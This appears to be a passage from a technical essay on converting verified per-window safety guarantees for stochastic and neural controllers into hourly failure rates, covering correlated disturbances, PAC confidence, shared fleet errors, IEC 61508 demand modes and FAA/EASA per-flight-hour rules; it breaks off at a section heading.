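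*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar rule for controllers that each have an entry set, an exit set and a time limit. If one controller's exit set overlaps another's entry set, the exit set must lie entirely inside that entry set. If each controller succeeds from every state in its entry set with at least its stated probability, the success probability calculated from the graph is a lower bound on that of the whole system.

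Their method can also work backwards from a required probability for the whole task, using an optimisation to find the success probability each controller needs. For a route through five rooms with a target of 0.95, for example, each controller needs a success probability of about 0.99. If training shows that one controller can't meet its requirement, the optimisation raises the requirements on others or chooses a different route.

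Neary and colleagues estimate each controller's worst-case success probability from simulated runs because they can't compute it exactly, and this is the weak point of their method. The composition theorem is still correct, but its result is only as reliable as the estimates. If the simulations missed even a small region of bad entry states, the result would be invalid.

*Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) considers an unlimited sequence of reach-avoid tasks, which is closer to continuous operation. Its certificate is a neural network that takes the state and the task number as inputs and is trained on runs of the first few tasks. Sampled runs alone can't prove that the certificate's conditions hold for later tasks, so a claim about continuous operation would need a separate proof.

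### After a time-out

A time-out can leave the system outside every starting set. In Neary and colleagues' framework, the whole run then stops and counts as a failure, which keeps the composition rule valid. A simulated robot can stop at that point, but a drone that has run out of time is still in the air and needs a controller to take over.

If the fallback has its own guarantee, a time-out need not count as a failure. Suppose the system enters the unsafe set during a window with probability at most u and times out with probability at most t, and recovery from a time-out fails with probability at most r. The failure probability per cycle is then at most u + tr.

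The two hypothetical controllers from the first section both succeed in 99.0% of windows, so counting time-outs as failures gives each a rate of 3.6 per hour at 360 cycles per hour. Controller A enters the unsafe set in 0.1% of windows and times out in 0.9%, while B enters it in 0.9% and times out in 0.1%. If recovery from a time-out fails 1% of the time, A's rate falls to 0.39 per hour but B's only to 3.2.

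This calculation needs a separate bound on unsafe entries, which the reach-avoid probability does not provide. The recovery guarantee must also hold from every state the system can be in after a time-out. If the recovery ends in the starting set, the composition rule applies to the window and recovery together, with p = 1 − u − tr.

### Missions of random length

Without a time limit there are no time-outs, but the number of windows per hour is no longer fixed. A delivery flight may take ten minutes or forty. The renewal-reward theorem handles this case. If a mission fails with probability 1 − p and each new mission starts afresh, then in the long run

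failures per hour = (1 − p)/E[T],

where E[T] is the mean length in hours of a full cycle, from one start to the next. After n cycles there have been about n(1 − p) failures in about nE[T] hours, and n cancels. *A Two-Part Controller Synthesis Approach for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2021) proves a related result, that the long-run share of time a system spends in a given state equals the mean time it spends there per cycle divided by the mean cycle length.

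Suppose that a flight fails with probability 0.001 whatever its length, and that half of all flights take 5 minutes and half take 55. The mean flight time is 30 minutes, so the failure rate is 0.002 per hour. Averaging the separate rates for short and long flights would give about 0.0065 per hour, more than three times too high, because short flights make up half of all flights but only a twelfth of the flying time.

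The formula still gives a bound when the cycles differ. If, from every state in the starting set, the failure probability is at most 1 − p and the mean cycle time is at least m, then the long-run failure rate is at most (1 − p)/m.

An upper limit on the failure rate requires a lower limit on the mean cycle time E[T], because the same risk per mission produces more failures per hour when missions are shorter. Reach-avoid certificates give only an upper limit on E[T], because their decrease condition limits how long the system takes to arrive on average.

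The reach-avoid certificate for the running example shows how large the error can be. It bounded the failure probability at 0.0078. Its expected decrease of at least 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ per step implies a mean arrival time of at most about 410 steps, or 41 seconds. Dividing 0.0078 by 41 seconds gives 0.7 failures per hour. But without noise, the loop would go from the edge of the starting set to the goal in seven steps, or 0.7 seconds. If each cycle were that short, the same risk per cycle would allow 40 failures per hour.

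Physical limits can provide the missing lower bound on duration. In the nine-room example, the point moves at most 0.1 per step and neighbouring goal regions are 0.8 apart, so each trip takes at least eight steps. Xia and Cosner derive a similar bound for a simulated hopping robot. In the model's units, the robot always leaves the ground with an upward speed of at least 0.35, and gravity reduces that speed by 1 per unit of time. Without noise, it would rise for at least 0.35 time units. They halve this to allow for noise, and prove that a hop lasts at least 0.175 units with probability very close to 1.

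Over 76,658 simulated landings, the average hop lasted 2.30 time units, 13 times the proven lower bound, so a failure rate based on that bound would be 13 times higher than one based on the measured average. The robot needs several hops to lose its excess energy. The decrease condition gives an upper bound of 200 units on the mean time for this whole recovery, but the simulated mean was 32.6, so using 200 as the cycle time would understate the failure rate by a factor of about six.

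Operational records, when they exist, give a much tighter estimate of the mean flight time. If 1,000 logged flights average 20 minutes with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the mean is known to within about 0.6 minutes at 95% confidence. The estimate applies only while the machine is used in the same way. If the operator switches to 10-minute flights and the failure probability per flight does not change, the hourly failure rate doubles.

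## Which kinds of independence the calculation needs

An hourly figure built from window guarantees can rest on three separate assumptions that are often all called "independence". The first is that the disturbance at each step is independent of earlier disturbances. The second is that the outcome of each window is independent of the others. The third is that the model used in the proof is equally accurate in every window. The certificates described so far need the first assumption, while the composition rule gives a survival bound without the second. The third determines whether 3.6 expected failures per hour means frequent failures or a small chance that every window fails.

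### Disturbances that last longer than a step

A gust that pushes a drone to the left will probably still push it to the left a tenth of a second later. To give the running example such a disturbance, let

w(k+1) = r w(k) + √(1 − r²) e(k),

where r is the correlation between successive disturbances and the e(k) are independent standard normal numbers. The square root keeps the standard deviation of w at 1, so each kick is as large as before. Write the loop as x(k+1) = a x(k) + b w(k), with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. Let V be the long-run variance of x, and C the long-run covariance of x(k) and w(k).

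1. Multiply the equations for x(k+1) and w(k+1) and take the expectation. Since e(k) is independent of everything up to step k, this gives C = r(aC + b), so C = rb/(1 − ar).
2. Square the equation for x(k+1) and take the expectation. This gives V = a²V + b² + 2abC.
3. Substitute C and solve for V:

V = b²/(1 − a²) × (1 + ar)/(1 − ar).

The first factor is the variance under independent disturbances. The second is 1 when r = 0 and 2.64 when r = 0.5. The correlation therefore moves the safety limit from 4.4 standard deviations away to 2.7, and the probability of being beyond it rises about 550-fold:

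| Correlation between successive steps | Standard deviation of x | Long-run probability of \|x\| ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.141 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0 | 0.229 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 | 0.251 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.5 | 0.372 | 7.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.933 | 0.777 | 0.20 |

Negative correlation makes the loop safer because successive kicks partly cancel. Wind is usually positively correlated, and the last row represents a gust that loses half its strength in one second. Sampling the same gust 50 times per second instead of 10 would raise the correlation between steps from 0.933 to 0.986, so a faster controller makes the independence assumption less accurate.

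When the disturbances have a correlation of 0.5, the loop fails within 100 steps with probability above 0.05 from every position in the starting set, which exceeds the certificate's bound of 0.0097. The proof is correct, but it assumes independent disturbances, and the machine's are correlated. If the loop kept running after each failure, it would enter the unsafe set about 80 times per hour, compared with 0.33 times under independent disturbances.

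### Adding the memory to the state

Treating the pair (x, w) as the state restores the Markov property, because the next pair depends only on the current pair and the new random number e(k). Certificates and the composition rule then work as before, with a function B(x, w) of both variables. No valid certificate for this enlarged system can prove 0.99 over 100 steps, because that claim is false.

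The enlarged state makes verification harder, and the starting set has to limit the disturbance as well as the position. For example, it might require |x| ≤ 0.57 and |w| ≤ 3, so the guarantee would not cover a window that begins in a stronger gust. A reset also has to bring both variables back into range, but landing a drone and launching it again resets only its position, not the wind.

The controller can also use the correlation between disturbances to improve its performance. Half of each disturbance carries over to the next step, so the controller can cancel that part in advance by applying u(k) = −0.2x(k) − 0.05w(k−1). It can calculate w(k−1) from the difference between the measured state and the state the model predicted without a disturbance. Only the new part of each disturbance then affects the state, and the long-run probability of |x| ≥ 1 falls to 4.8 × 10⁻⁷, lower than under independent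 disturbances. This calculation assumes exact measurements and a correct model of the disturbance.

Perception errors need the same treatment. Suppose the disturbances are again independent, but the controller receives x + s instead of x, where s is an error with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the error takes a new independent value at every step, the long-run probability of |x| ≥ 1 is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. If it keeps one value throughout, x settles around −2s instead of zero, and the probability is 0.12. In low sun, a camera may make the same lane-marking error in every frame until the light changes, so testing it on shuffled, unrelated images would not reveal this risk.

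### Windows that affect each other

Bounding the expected number of failures does not require independence between windows. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so if each of n windows fails with probability at most q, the expected number of failures is at most nq. The probability of surviving all n windows is at least 1 − nq, however the windows depend on each other. The tighter bound (1 − q)ⁿ requires each window's failure probability to be at most q whatever happened in the windows before it.

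An average failure probability of q is not enough to justify the product rule. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, describes a program with a one-byte counter that typically increases by three or four in each run and keeps its value between runs. The program fails when the counter passes 255, which happens between the 64th and the 86th run if the counter starts at zero. A run chosen at random therefore fails with a probability of about 1.4%. The product rule would give a 25% chance of 100 runs without failure, but the true chance is zero.

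In the running example, the state at the end of a window has the same role as the counter. A window that begins at x = 0.9 has a 2.9% chance of failing on its first step, whereas one that begins at zero has about a 0.08% chance of failing at any point in its 100 steps. Fewer than one window in 10,000 ends as far out as 0.9, so the dependence between windows hardly changes the hourly figure.

An operator who observes the state can update the guarantee. In *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions*, Feng, An and Xu use one certificate to put an upper bound on the probability that the system both produces the observations and fails, and another to put a lower bound on the probability of the observations. Subtracting the ratio of the first bound to the second from one gives a lower bound on the probability of safety given the observations.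 The updated probability can be higher or lower than the original. The method still assumes independent disturbances with a known distribution.

### A model that is right or wrong everywhere

A perception error that never changes is effectively a modeling error, and it affects every window. Its effect on the hourly figure is easiest to see by comparing two hypothetical cases, each with 360 windows per hour and a failure probability of 0.01 per window.

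In the first world, every window fails independently with probability 0.01. In the second, the model is wrong with probability 0.01, in which case every window fails; otherwise, none do. If operation restarts after each failure, both worlds have 3.6 expected failures in an hour of 360 windows. But the probability of an hour without failure is 0.99³⁶⁰, or 0.027, in the first world and 0.99 in the second.

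Most real doubts about a model lie between these extremes. Suppose that the failure probability per window is 0.001 with probability 0.9 and 0.091 with probability 0.1. The average is again 0.01 and the expected count is still 3.6, but the one-hour survival probability is 0.63. A machine that survives the hour almost certainly has the lower failure probability, so its expected count for the next hour falls to 0.36, whereas in the first world it would stay at 3.6.

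One inequality covers all these cases. Let Q be the unknown failure probability per window, with average q, and suppose the windows are independent once Q is fixed.

1. For a given Q, the probability of surviving n windows is (1 − Q)ⁿ. The overall survival probability is the average of this, E[(1 − Q)ⁿ].
2. The function (1 − t)ⁿ is convex for t between 0 and 1, so it lies on or above its tangent at q: (1 − t)ⁿ ≥ (1 − q)ⁿ − n(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹(t − q).
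3. Set t = Q and take the average. Since Q − q averages to zero, E[(1 − Q)ⁿ] ≥ (1 − q)ⁿ.

This is Jensen's inequality for the function (1 − t)ⁿ. The survival probability is also at most 1 − q, because (1 − Q)ⁿ is never more than 1 − Q. With q = 0.01 and n = 360, it must lie between 0.027 and 0.99, and the two worlds are exactly at these limits.

For a single machine, then, assuming independence when the model is uncertain underestimates the time to first failure. The inequality does not apply to Ladkin's counter, because its runs remain dependent even when everything about the program is known.

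### What a fleet has in common

Suppose an operator has 1,000 machines that all use the same trained network, and each has a 1% chance of failing in its first window. If the failures are independent, about 10 machines fail in that window, and the chance that none do is 4 × 10⁻⁵. If the machines all fail together or not at all, there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number of failures is 10 in both cases, but the second can be much worse for the operator, who can keep spare machines and repair crews for ten failures but probably not for a thousand at once.

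Shared error also undermines redundancy. Suppose a machine carries a backup controller and fails only if both controllers fail. If they fail independently, with probability 0.01 each, the machine fails with probability 0.0001. If both run the same network on the same wrong model, they fail together, so the probability is 0.01 and the backup adds nothing. The tangent argument applied to t² gives E[Q²] ≥ q², so assuming independence is optimistic here.

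Evidence from a fleet's operating record has the same weakness. Daniels and Tudor, in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022), imagine a program that always fails on 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failure and then fails on the next leap day. A fleet of 1,000 copies would accumulate 35 million failure-free hours, and then every copy would fail on the same day.

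That record would look excellent by the usual statistical tables. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists 30 million failure-free hours as enough for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, but only if future inputs have exactly the same distribution as those in the record. Ladkin makes this point in reply to Daniels and Tudor. The leap-day program violates the condition because the date is an input and the record contains no leap day.

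Daniels and Tudor also doubt that running a million copies for one hour is equivalent to running one copy for a million hours. Ladkin answers that a million trials of one copy and one trial each of a million copies define the same, or very nearly the same, random process. He is right if every trial draws its inputs independently from the same distribution. Machines that share a calendar, a weather system or a set of network weights do not meet that condition, and adding more of them does not test what they have in common.

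### Failure probability and confidence

When a tool learns a certificate from samples, its guarantee contains two easily confused probabilities. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) considers a system with known equations but an unknown disturbance distribution. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The tool takes M independent samples of the disturbance and searches for a certificate that works for all of them. With confidence at least 1 − δ, if the tool accepts a certificate, the system stays in the certified set for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ.

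The failure probability ε describes the machine in operation. Here it applies at every step, and in a guarantee for a whole window it applies each time a window starts. The confidence parameter δ describes the draw of the samples, which happened once, before the machine was switched on. If the samples were misleading, they affect every hour and every machine that relies on the certificate, which is the same kind of shared error as in the second world.

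For example, if ε is 10⁻⁶ per step, δ is 0.001 and there are 36,000 steps per hour, the probability of failure in one hour is at most 0.035, with 99.9% confidence. If misleading data meant certain failure, the total probability of failure would be at most 0.036. Over ten hours, these bounds are 0.302 and 0.303. Adding δ again for each of the 360 windows in an hour would wrongly add 0.36 to the one-hour bound.

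An average over all possible data sets could still include up to 360δ failures per hour, if the machine restarted after every failure as in the second world. But that average mixes machines for which the bound holds with machines for which the proof guarantees nothing. It is clearer to report both the bound and the confidence, as in "at most 0.036 failures per hour, with 99.9% confidence."

The two parameters also have very different costs. Wu and Wagner's team prove that

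M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m)

samples are enough, where m is the number of adjustable coefficients in the certificate. With ε = 0.03, δ = 0.001 and 15 coefficients, this gives 1,461 samples. Making δ a million times smaller raises the number only to 2,382, while making ε a million times smaller requires a million times as many samples. An engineer can therefore make δ negligible at little cost, but reducing ε to the level of a strict hourly target is far more expensive.

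One δ can cover a whole run only if the guarantee holds for all states at once, which Wu and colleagues call a state-uniform guarantee. They also derive a state-pointwise guarantee, which holds with confidence 1 − δ for any one state chosen in advance. They do not extend the pointwise result beyond a single step, because different data sets may be misleading about different states and a run visits many states that nobody can list beforehand.

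The uniform guarantee requires a certificate that is linear in its coefficients. The pointwise guarantee allows other kinds of certificate, but with the same 15 coefficients its formula requires 19,371 samples, about 13 times as many as the uniform guarantee does, for a weaker result. A second pointwise method estimates the certificate's expected value from the samples. Its guarantee becomes uniform for systems that are linear in each region of the state space and have an additive disturbance, because the only sampling error is then in the average disturbance, which is the same for every state.

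Each new data set can add up to δ to the chance of accepting a false guarantee. If a team certifies 20 controllers, each with new data and δ = 0.001, the chance that the tool accepts at least one false guarantee can be as high as 2%. The same limit applies if a team redraws the data up to 20 times until the tool accepts. The share of accepted certificates that are false can also exceed δ. If the tool accepts only 1% of data sets, a δ of 0.001 allows up to a tenth of the accepted certificates to be false.

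Choices that depend on the certification data can also invalidate the sample count. In their work on all-time safety, Wu and colleagues use one data set to fix some auxiliary polynomials in the proof and a second, independent set to certify the result. The first set then has no effect on the confidence, and the formula needs only one extra coefficient.

The value of δ accounts for bad luck in drawing the samples, but not for samples from the wrong source. Data from calm days are of little use for predicting disturbances in storms, however small δ is. Consecutive readings from a flight log also violate the assumption that the samples are independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between successive readings, 1,461 readings give about as much information about the average disturbance as 487 independent ones.

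### Bernoulli and Poisson processes

A failure rate per demand is based on an idealised Bernoulli process, a sequence of trials that each fail with the same probability p, regardless of earlier results. The first failure comes at trial k with probability (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹p, and it takes 1/p trials on average to reach it. A failure rate per hour of continuous operation is based on an idealised Poisson process, in which failures occur at a constant rate λ and the numbers of failures in separate time intervals are independent. The time to the first failure has density λe^(−λt) and mean 1/λ.

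Both processes are memoryless, so the chance of failure in the next hour does not depend on how long the system has already run. If the mean time to failure is 100 hours, then after 50 hours without failure the mean remaining time is still 100 hours.

Such models can apply to software, even though the same input always gives the same result, because the inputs arrive at random. Ladkin's *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (2017) explains this with an urn of balls, each of which represents an input. A ball is white if the program handles that input correctly and black if it fails. Each trial is a random draw from the urn. The draws form a Bernoulli process only if each ball goes back into the urn before the next draw and the program starts every trial from the same internal state.

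An emergency shutdown device for a nuclear reactor can meet these conditions. In Ladkin's simplified version, the device issues a shutdown command when a signal stays high for a set time, then clears all its memory before the next use. An operating system may not meet them. Ladkin and Littlewood note that the Linux kernel leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up as a seed for random numbers, so some data carries over from one run to the next. They also require the record to include every failure, since an overlooked failure makes the software look more reliable than it is.

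Programs with internal memory can qualify if they return to a defined initial state at the end of each cycle. Ladkin and Littlewood treat all the inputs a program receives during one cycle as a single input. A window with a reset fits this description, with the starting state and the N disturbances together as the single input. For an exact Bernoulli process, the starting state must also follow the same distribution in every window, independently of the past, whereas the composition rule requires only that it lie in the starting set.

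Feedback controllers are harder to fit into this scheme because their trials are not memoryless. A controller has to keep recent measurements to calculate rates of change. Ladkin (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, reports that he tried treating each control step as a very quick demand and found this was wrong. He adds that he has not yet found a way to derive a mean time to failure for continuously operating software.

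The running example has this problem even though its controller stores no measurements. Each step depends on the physical state left by the previous one, so the steps are not Bernoulli trials. Yet the time to the first failure is almost memoryless, because the effect of the starting state fades long before the loop fails. If the model is right, the mean time to failure that Ladkin was looking for does exist for a loop that satisfies the Markov property and settles quickly compared with its lifetime.

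Repeated failures form a Poisson process only if the loop also settles again after each failure. If it continues from the unsafe set instead, one excursion can produce several entries into that set in quick succession, and correlated disturbances can prolong the excursion.

A Bernoulli process and a Poisson process can describe the same function. Ladkin argues against this in *No Non-Trivial Poisson Process is at the Same Time a Non-Trivial Bernoulli Process* (2017), but his proof assumes that every time interval of a given length contains the same number of trials. If demands arrive as a Poisson process at an average of μ per hour, and each fails independently with probability p, the outcomes form a Bernoulli process and the failures form a Poisson process with rate μp. Verification can bound p, but estimating μ requires knowing how people use the machine.

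## Exposure and the choice between per hour and per demand

A machine encounters different situations at different frequencies. An aircraft cruises for hours, lands once per flight and rarely meets another aircraft on a collision course. Even if the controllers for these situations all have the same certified failure probability per use, they contribute very different amounts to the hourly failure rate.

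### The exposure formula

Let νᵢ be the number of times per hour that situation i occurs, and let qᵢ be an upper bound on the failure probability each time. Some operating time also falls outside every condition for which anyone has proved a bound. Let s be the share of that time and r the number of failures per hour during it. Then

failures per hour ≤ ν₁q₁ + ν₂q₂ + … + s × r.

The occurrences need not be independent, because expectations add. But each qᵢ has to hold for every occurrence, whatever happened before it, which a worst case over starting states ensures. If qᵢ is an average instead, it has to be taken over occurrences, not hours. Suppose that each quiet hour has one encounter, with a failure probability of 0.001, and that equally common busy hours have nine encounters, each with a failure probability of 0.019. Averaging the probability over hours gives 0.01, and multiplying that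 by the mean of five encounters per hour gives 0.05 failures per hour. The correct figure is (0.001 + 9 × 0.019)/2 = 0.086, because most encounters happen in the hours when they are most dangerous.

With a bound of 0.01 per occurrence, four patterns of use give these results:

| Situation | Occurrences per hour | Failures per hour, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous control in 10-second windows | 360 | 3.6 |
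| One landing per two-hour flight | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| One encounter per 1,000 hours | 0.001 | 10⁻⁵ |
| A function needed at most once a year | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of about three million, although the bound per occurrence is the same. For the landing, 0.005 per flight hour and 0.01 per landing are both correct descriptions of the same risk. The last row uses calendar hours. If the machine operates for 2,000 hours a year, one call per year is 5 × 10⁻⁴ calls per operating hour, and the bound becomes 5 × 10⁻⁶ per operating hour.

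A poor controller can therefore have a low hourly failure rate if the machine seldom needs it. An emergency function that fails once in 100 demands is unreliable by most standards, even if demands are so rare that it fails only once per million hours. The hourly rate depends on where and how people use the machine, as well as on the controller's probability of failure per demand.

### Time outside the certified conditions

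The term s × r can exceed all the other terms combined, because a controller may fail far more often outside its certified conditions than within them. In the running example, the loop enters the unsafe set about 0.33 times per hour under independent disturbances and about 80 times per hour when successive disturbances have a correlation of 0.5. If disturbances are this correlated for 1% of the operating time, that time adds 0.8 entries per hour, more than twice as many as the other 99%. An average of 15 seconds of correlated disturbances per hour would double the total.

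The only ways to reduce this term are to widen the certified conditions, keep the machine out of uncertified conditions, or show that it fails less often in them than assumed. A tighter certificate does not reduce it.

If nobody knows how the controller behaves outside its certified conditions, a cautious engineer has to count every departure from them as a failure. The term is then the number of departures per hour. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for manufacturers of large airplanes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts 10⁻⁵ per flight hour as the probability of meeting gusts and turbulence at the design limit. A controller certified only for weaker gusts could therefore have up to 10⁻⁵ failures per flight hour from this source. To meet the limit of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition, the controller would have to survive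 all but one in 10,000 of the stronger gusts.

The FAA also limits how much credit a manufacturer can take for favourable conditions. For a condition the airplane is designed to handle, such as instrument flight in cloud, the analysis should usually assume a probability of 1. A manufacturer can't use the fact that most days are clear to claim a lower failure rate for a landing controller that works only in clear weather.

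### Failing before the call and failing during it

IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, divides safety functions by how often a demand occurs. According to Lundteigen and Rausand's summary in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, a function is in low-demand mode if demands come less than once a year and in high-demand mode if they come more often. In continuous mode the demand is always present. An emergency shutdown in a chemical plant is usually a low-demand function, while railway signalling operates in continuous mode.

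The standard uses the average probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFDavg) for low-demand functions and the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH) for the other two modes.

PFDavg sounds like the complement of a reach-avoid probability, but it measures something else. A shutdown valve can seize months before anyone needs it, and nobody notices until the next test or the next emergency. PFDavg is the probability that the function is already in such a failed state, averaged over the interval between tests. If hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ and a test every τ hours reveals them, the probability of being failed at time t after a test is about λt, and its average over the interval is

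PFDavg ≈ λτ/2.

With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test every year, or 8,760 hours, this is 0.0044.

A reach-avoid guarantee starts from the opposite assumption. The computer is running, the sensors work, the controller has taken over in the starting set, and the only question is whether the disturbances defeat it. The failure probability per demand is therefore

PFDavg + (1 − PFDavg) × q ≤ PFDavg + q,

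where q = 1 − p is the failure bound for the response.

Lundteigen and Rausand make a similar distinction for a fire pump. Describing its reliability requires both PFDavg and the probability that the pump keeps running for the specified time once started.

Leaving out either term can change the classification of a system. Lundteigen and Rausand give a risk reduction factor (1/PFDavg) of 100 to 1,000 for safety integrity level 2, the second of the standard's four levels. A function with a PFDavg of 0.002 has a factor of 500, which is within that range. If its neural controller also fails in up to 1% of responses, the total could be as high as 0.012 and the factor as low as 83, which is below the range.

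The two kinds of failure also respond differently to frequent demands. For a low-demand function, the frequency of hazardous events from hidden failures is PFDavg times the demand rate. This product grows without limit as demands become more frequent, but each hidden failure causes at most one hazardous event before someone discovers and repairs it, so the product can't be right for frequent demands. Lundteigen and Rausand therefore give PFH as the upper limit on the frequency of hazardous events for high-demand functions.

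To calculate the values in between, let m be the average number of demands per test interval, and suppose that demands arrive randomly at a constant rate.

1. A hidden failure is equally likely to occur at any moment of the interval, so the time left until the next test is uniformly distributed between zero and τ.
2. If u is the fraction of the interval that remains, the probability of at least one demand before the test is 1 − e^(−mu).
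3. Averaging over u from zero to one gives 1 − (1 − e^(−m))/m.
4. Multiplying by λ gives the frequency of hazardous events.

With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, yearly tests and a response bound of 0.01, the hourly figures are:

| Demand rate | Already failed: PFDavg × demand rate | Already failed: with discovery | Fails during the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
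| Once a year | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Once a month | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Once an hour | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 |

The simple product is close to the corrected figure when demands are rare, 36% too high at one demand per year, and useless at one per hour. Lundteigen and Rausand ask why the standard sets its boundary at one demand per year. This calculation suggests that the boundary is reasonable for a function tested yearly, since the simple product begins to fail at roughly that rate. For a function tested monthly, the same argument would put the boundary at about one demand per month.

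Failures during the response have no such ceiling. Every demand is a new chance for the disturbances to cause a failure, and repairing hardware between demands doesn't reduce that chance. At one demand per hour, the hardware contributes 10⁻⁶ failures per hour and the response up to 0.01. A supplier who quotes only the PFH of the controller's electronics would leave out almost all of the certified risk.

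### Average probability per flight hour

Aviation regulators use one measure for all systems, the average probability per flight hour. The FAA defines it as the number of times a failure condition is expected to occur in the whole operating life of all airplanes of a type, divided by their total operating hours. The European counterpart, in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* (EASA is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency), has four steps:

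1. Estimate the duration T and the profile of an average flight.
2. Calculate the probability Pₖ of the failure condition on each flight k.
3. Average these probabilities over the N flights of the relevant period.
4. Divide by T.

The result is (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N)/(NT), or total expected occurrences divided by total flight time. This is the exposure formula for a situation that occurs once per flight, so ν = 1/T.

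MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability*, an essay on a personal website, derives the division by T from a safety budget. Suppose a hazard may occur with probability at most 0.01 in ten million flight hours. Those hours contain 10⁷/T flights, so the requirement is (10⁷/T) × P < 0.01, or P/T < 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Using one average flight can give the wrong answer when the failure probability does not grow in proportion to flight time. Suppose two redundant channels each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, are both working at the start of every flight, and cause a hazard only if both fail on the same flight. The hazard probability for a flight of T hours is about 10⁻¹⁰ × T². If half of all flights last one hour and half last nine, using the average flight of five hours gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, while averaging over the actual flights gives 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. FAA and EASA guidance require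 a better model when the difference is significant, and the FAA gives the example of a fluid leak that becomes critical only on longer flights.

These calculations were designed for component failures. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component no longer functions as intended, and it expects manufacturers to control design errors through the development process. A neural controller that runs as trained but loses control of the airplane in a gust fits neither category well. Component failure rates do not include this risk, so a reach-avoid bound can enter the calculation as a separate contribution to Pₖ.

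### Long flights, short flights and the FAA's one-hour rule

Dividing the probability of a landing failure by flight time favours airplanes that fly long routes. A probability of 0.01 becomes 0.005 per flight hour if flights last two hours and 0.001 if they last ten, although the landing is equally dangerous. A limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour therefore allows a landing system to be ten times as likely to fail per landing on ten-hour flights as on one-hour flights.

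The FAA and EASA treat this differently. EASA bases the probability on the time at risk, meaning the part of the flight in which the failure matters, and then divides by the duration of the whole flight. Since its revision of 2024, the FAA's guidance instead applies the requirement per flight when a failure condition arises only in certain phases. To convert the result to an hourly figure, the manufacturer divides it by one hour, however long the flight is:

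| Mean flight | Per landing | Per flight hour, EASA | Per flight hour, FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1 hour | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 hours | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 10 hours | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* calls the one-hour rule a misunderstanding. It argues that the division exists only to make airplanes with different flight lengths comparable in fatalities per passenger mile, so it doesn't matter whether a flight's risk falls in one phase or is spread over all of them. According to the critique, the FAA's 1982 and 1988 versions already contained a similar but vaguer exception, which an expert group deliberately removed from a draft in 2002.

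The rule holds every landing system to the same standard per landing, which a passenger making one trip has reason to prefer. But the number it produces is not a rate by the FAA's own definition. If a fleet makes two-hour flights with a landing failure probability of 10⁻⁸, a million flight hours contain 500,000 landings and 0.005 expected failures, while the FAA's one-hour figure would predict 0.01. For half-hour flights, it would predict half the true number. The exposure formula therefore needs EASA's figure, and the FAA's is better understood as a limit per landing in different units.

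The FAA also changed the averaging step for hidden failures. EASA adds the probabilities that the failure is present on each flight and divides the sum by N. The FAA's text still describes this method, but its printed formula for a component in an unknown state divides the probability for a single unspecified flight by N.

The difference can be large. Suppose a backup controller fails unnoticed at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, flights last two hours, and mechanics test the controller every 1,000 flights. The probability that it is in a failed state on flight k is about 2 × 10⁻⁶k. The average over the 1,000 flights is 0.001, the same as PFDavg for a test interval of 2,000 hours. Dividing that average by two hours gives 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The FAA's printed formula gives 10⁻⁹ for the first flight and 10⁻⁶ for the last.

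The value for the last flight is the component's failure rate. This supports MathPages' guess that the revision was meant to replace the probability of being failed with the rate of failing. For a backup, the rate alone is a poor measure of danger. In the critique's example, a hidden failure occurs seven times in the life of a fleet. The fleet makes 70 flights without protection if mechanics find each failure after ten flights, and 70,000 if they find it after 10,000, although the failure rate is the same in both cases. A manufacturer who follows the FAA's wording instead of its printed formula still gets EASA's result.

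Units cause a further discrepancy in a worked example that both regulators publish, a fault tree for a 2.5-hour flight. One combination consists of a failure with a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight and a hidden failure with a probability of 0.004. The FAA lists the product, 1.0 × 10⁻⁹, while EASA divides it by 2.5 and lists 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. In its comments on the example, the FAA compares probabilities per flight with limits per flight hour. This changes none of its verdicts on individual combinations, but it matters for the total of all seven, which is 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight in the FAA's version and 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour in EASA's. Only the FAA's figure exceeds 10⁻⁹, the limit per flight hour.

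### Finding out how often a situation occurs

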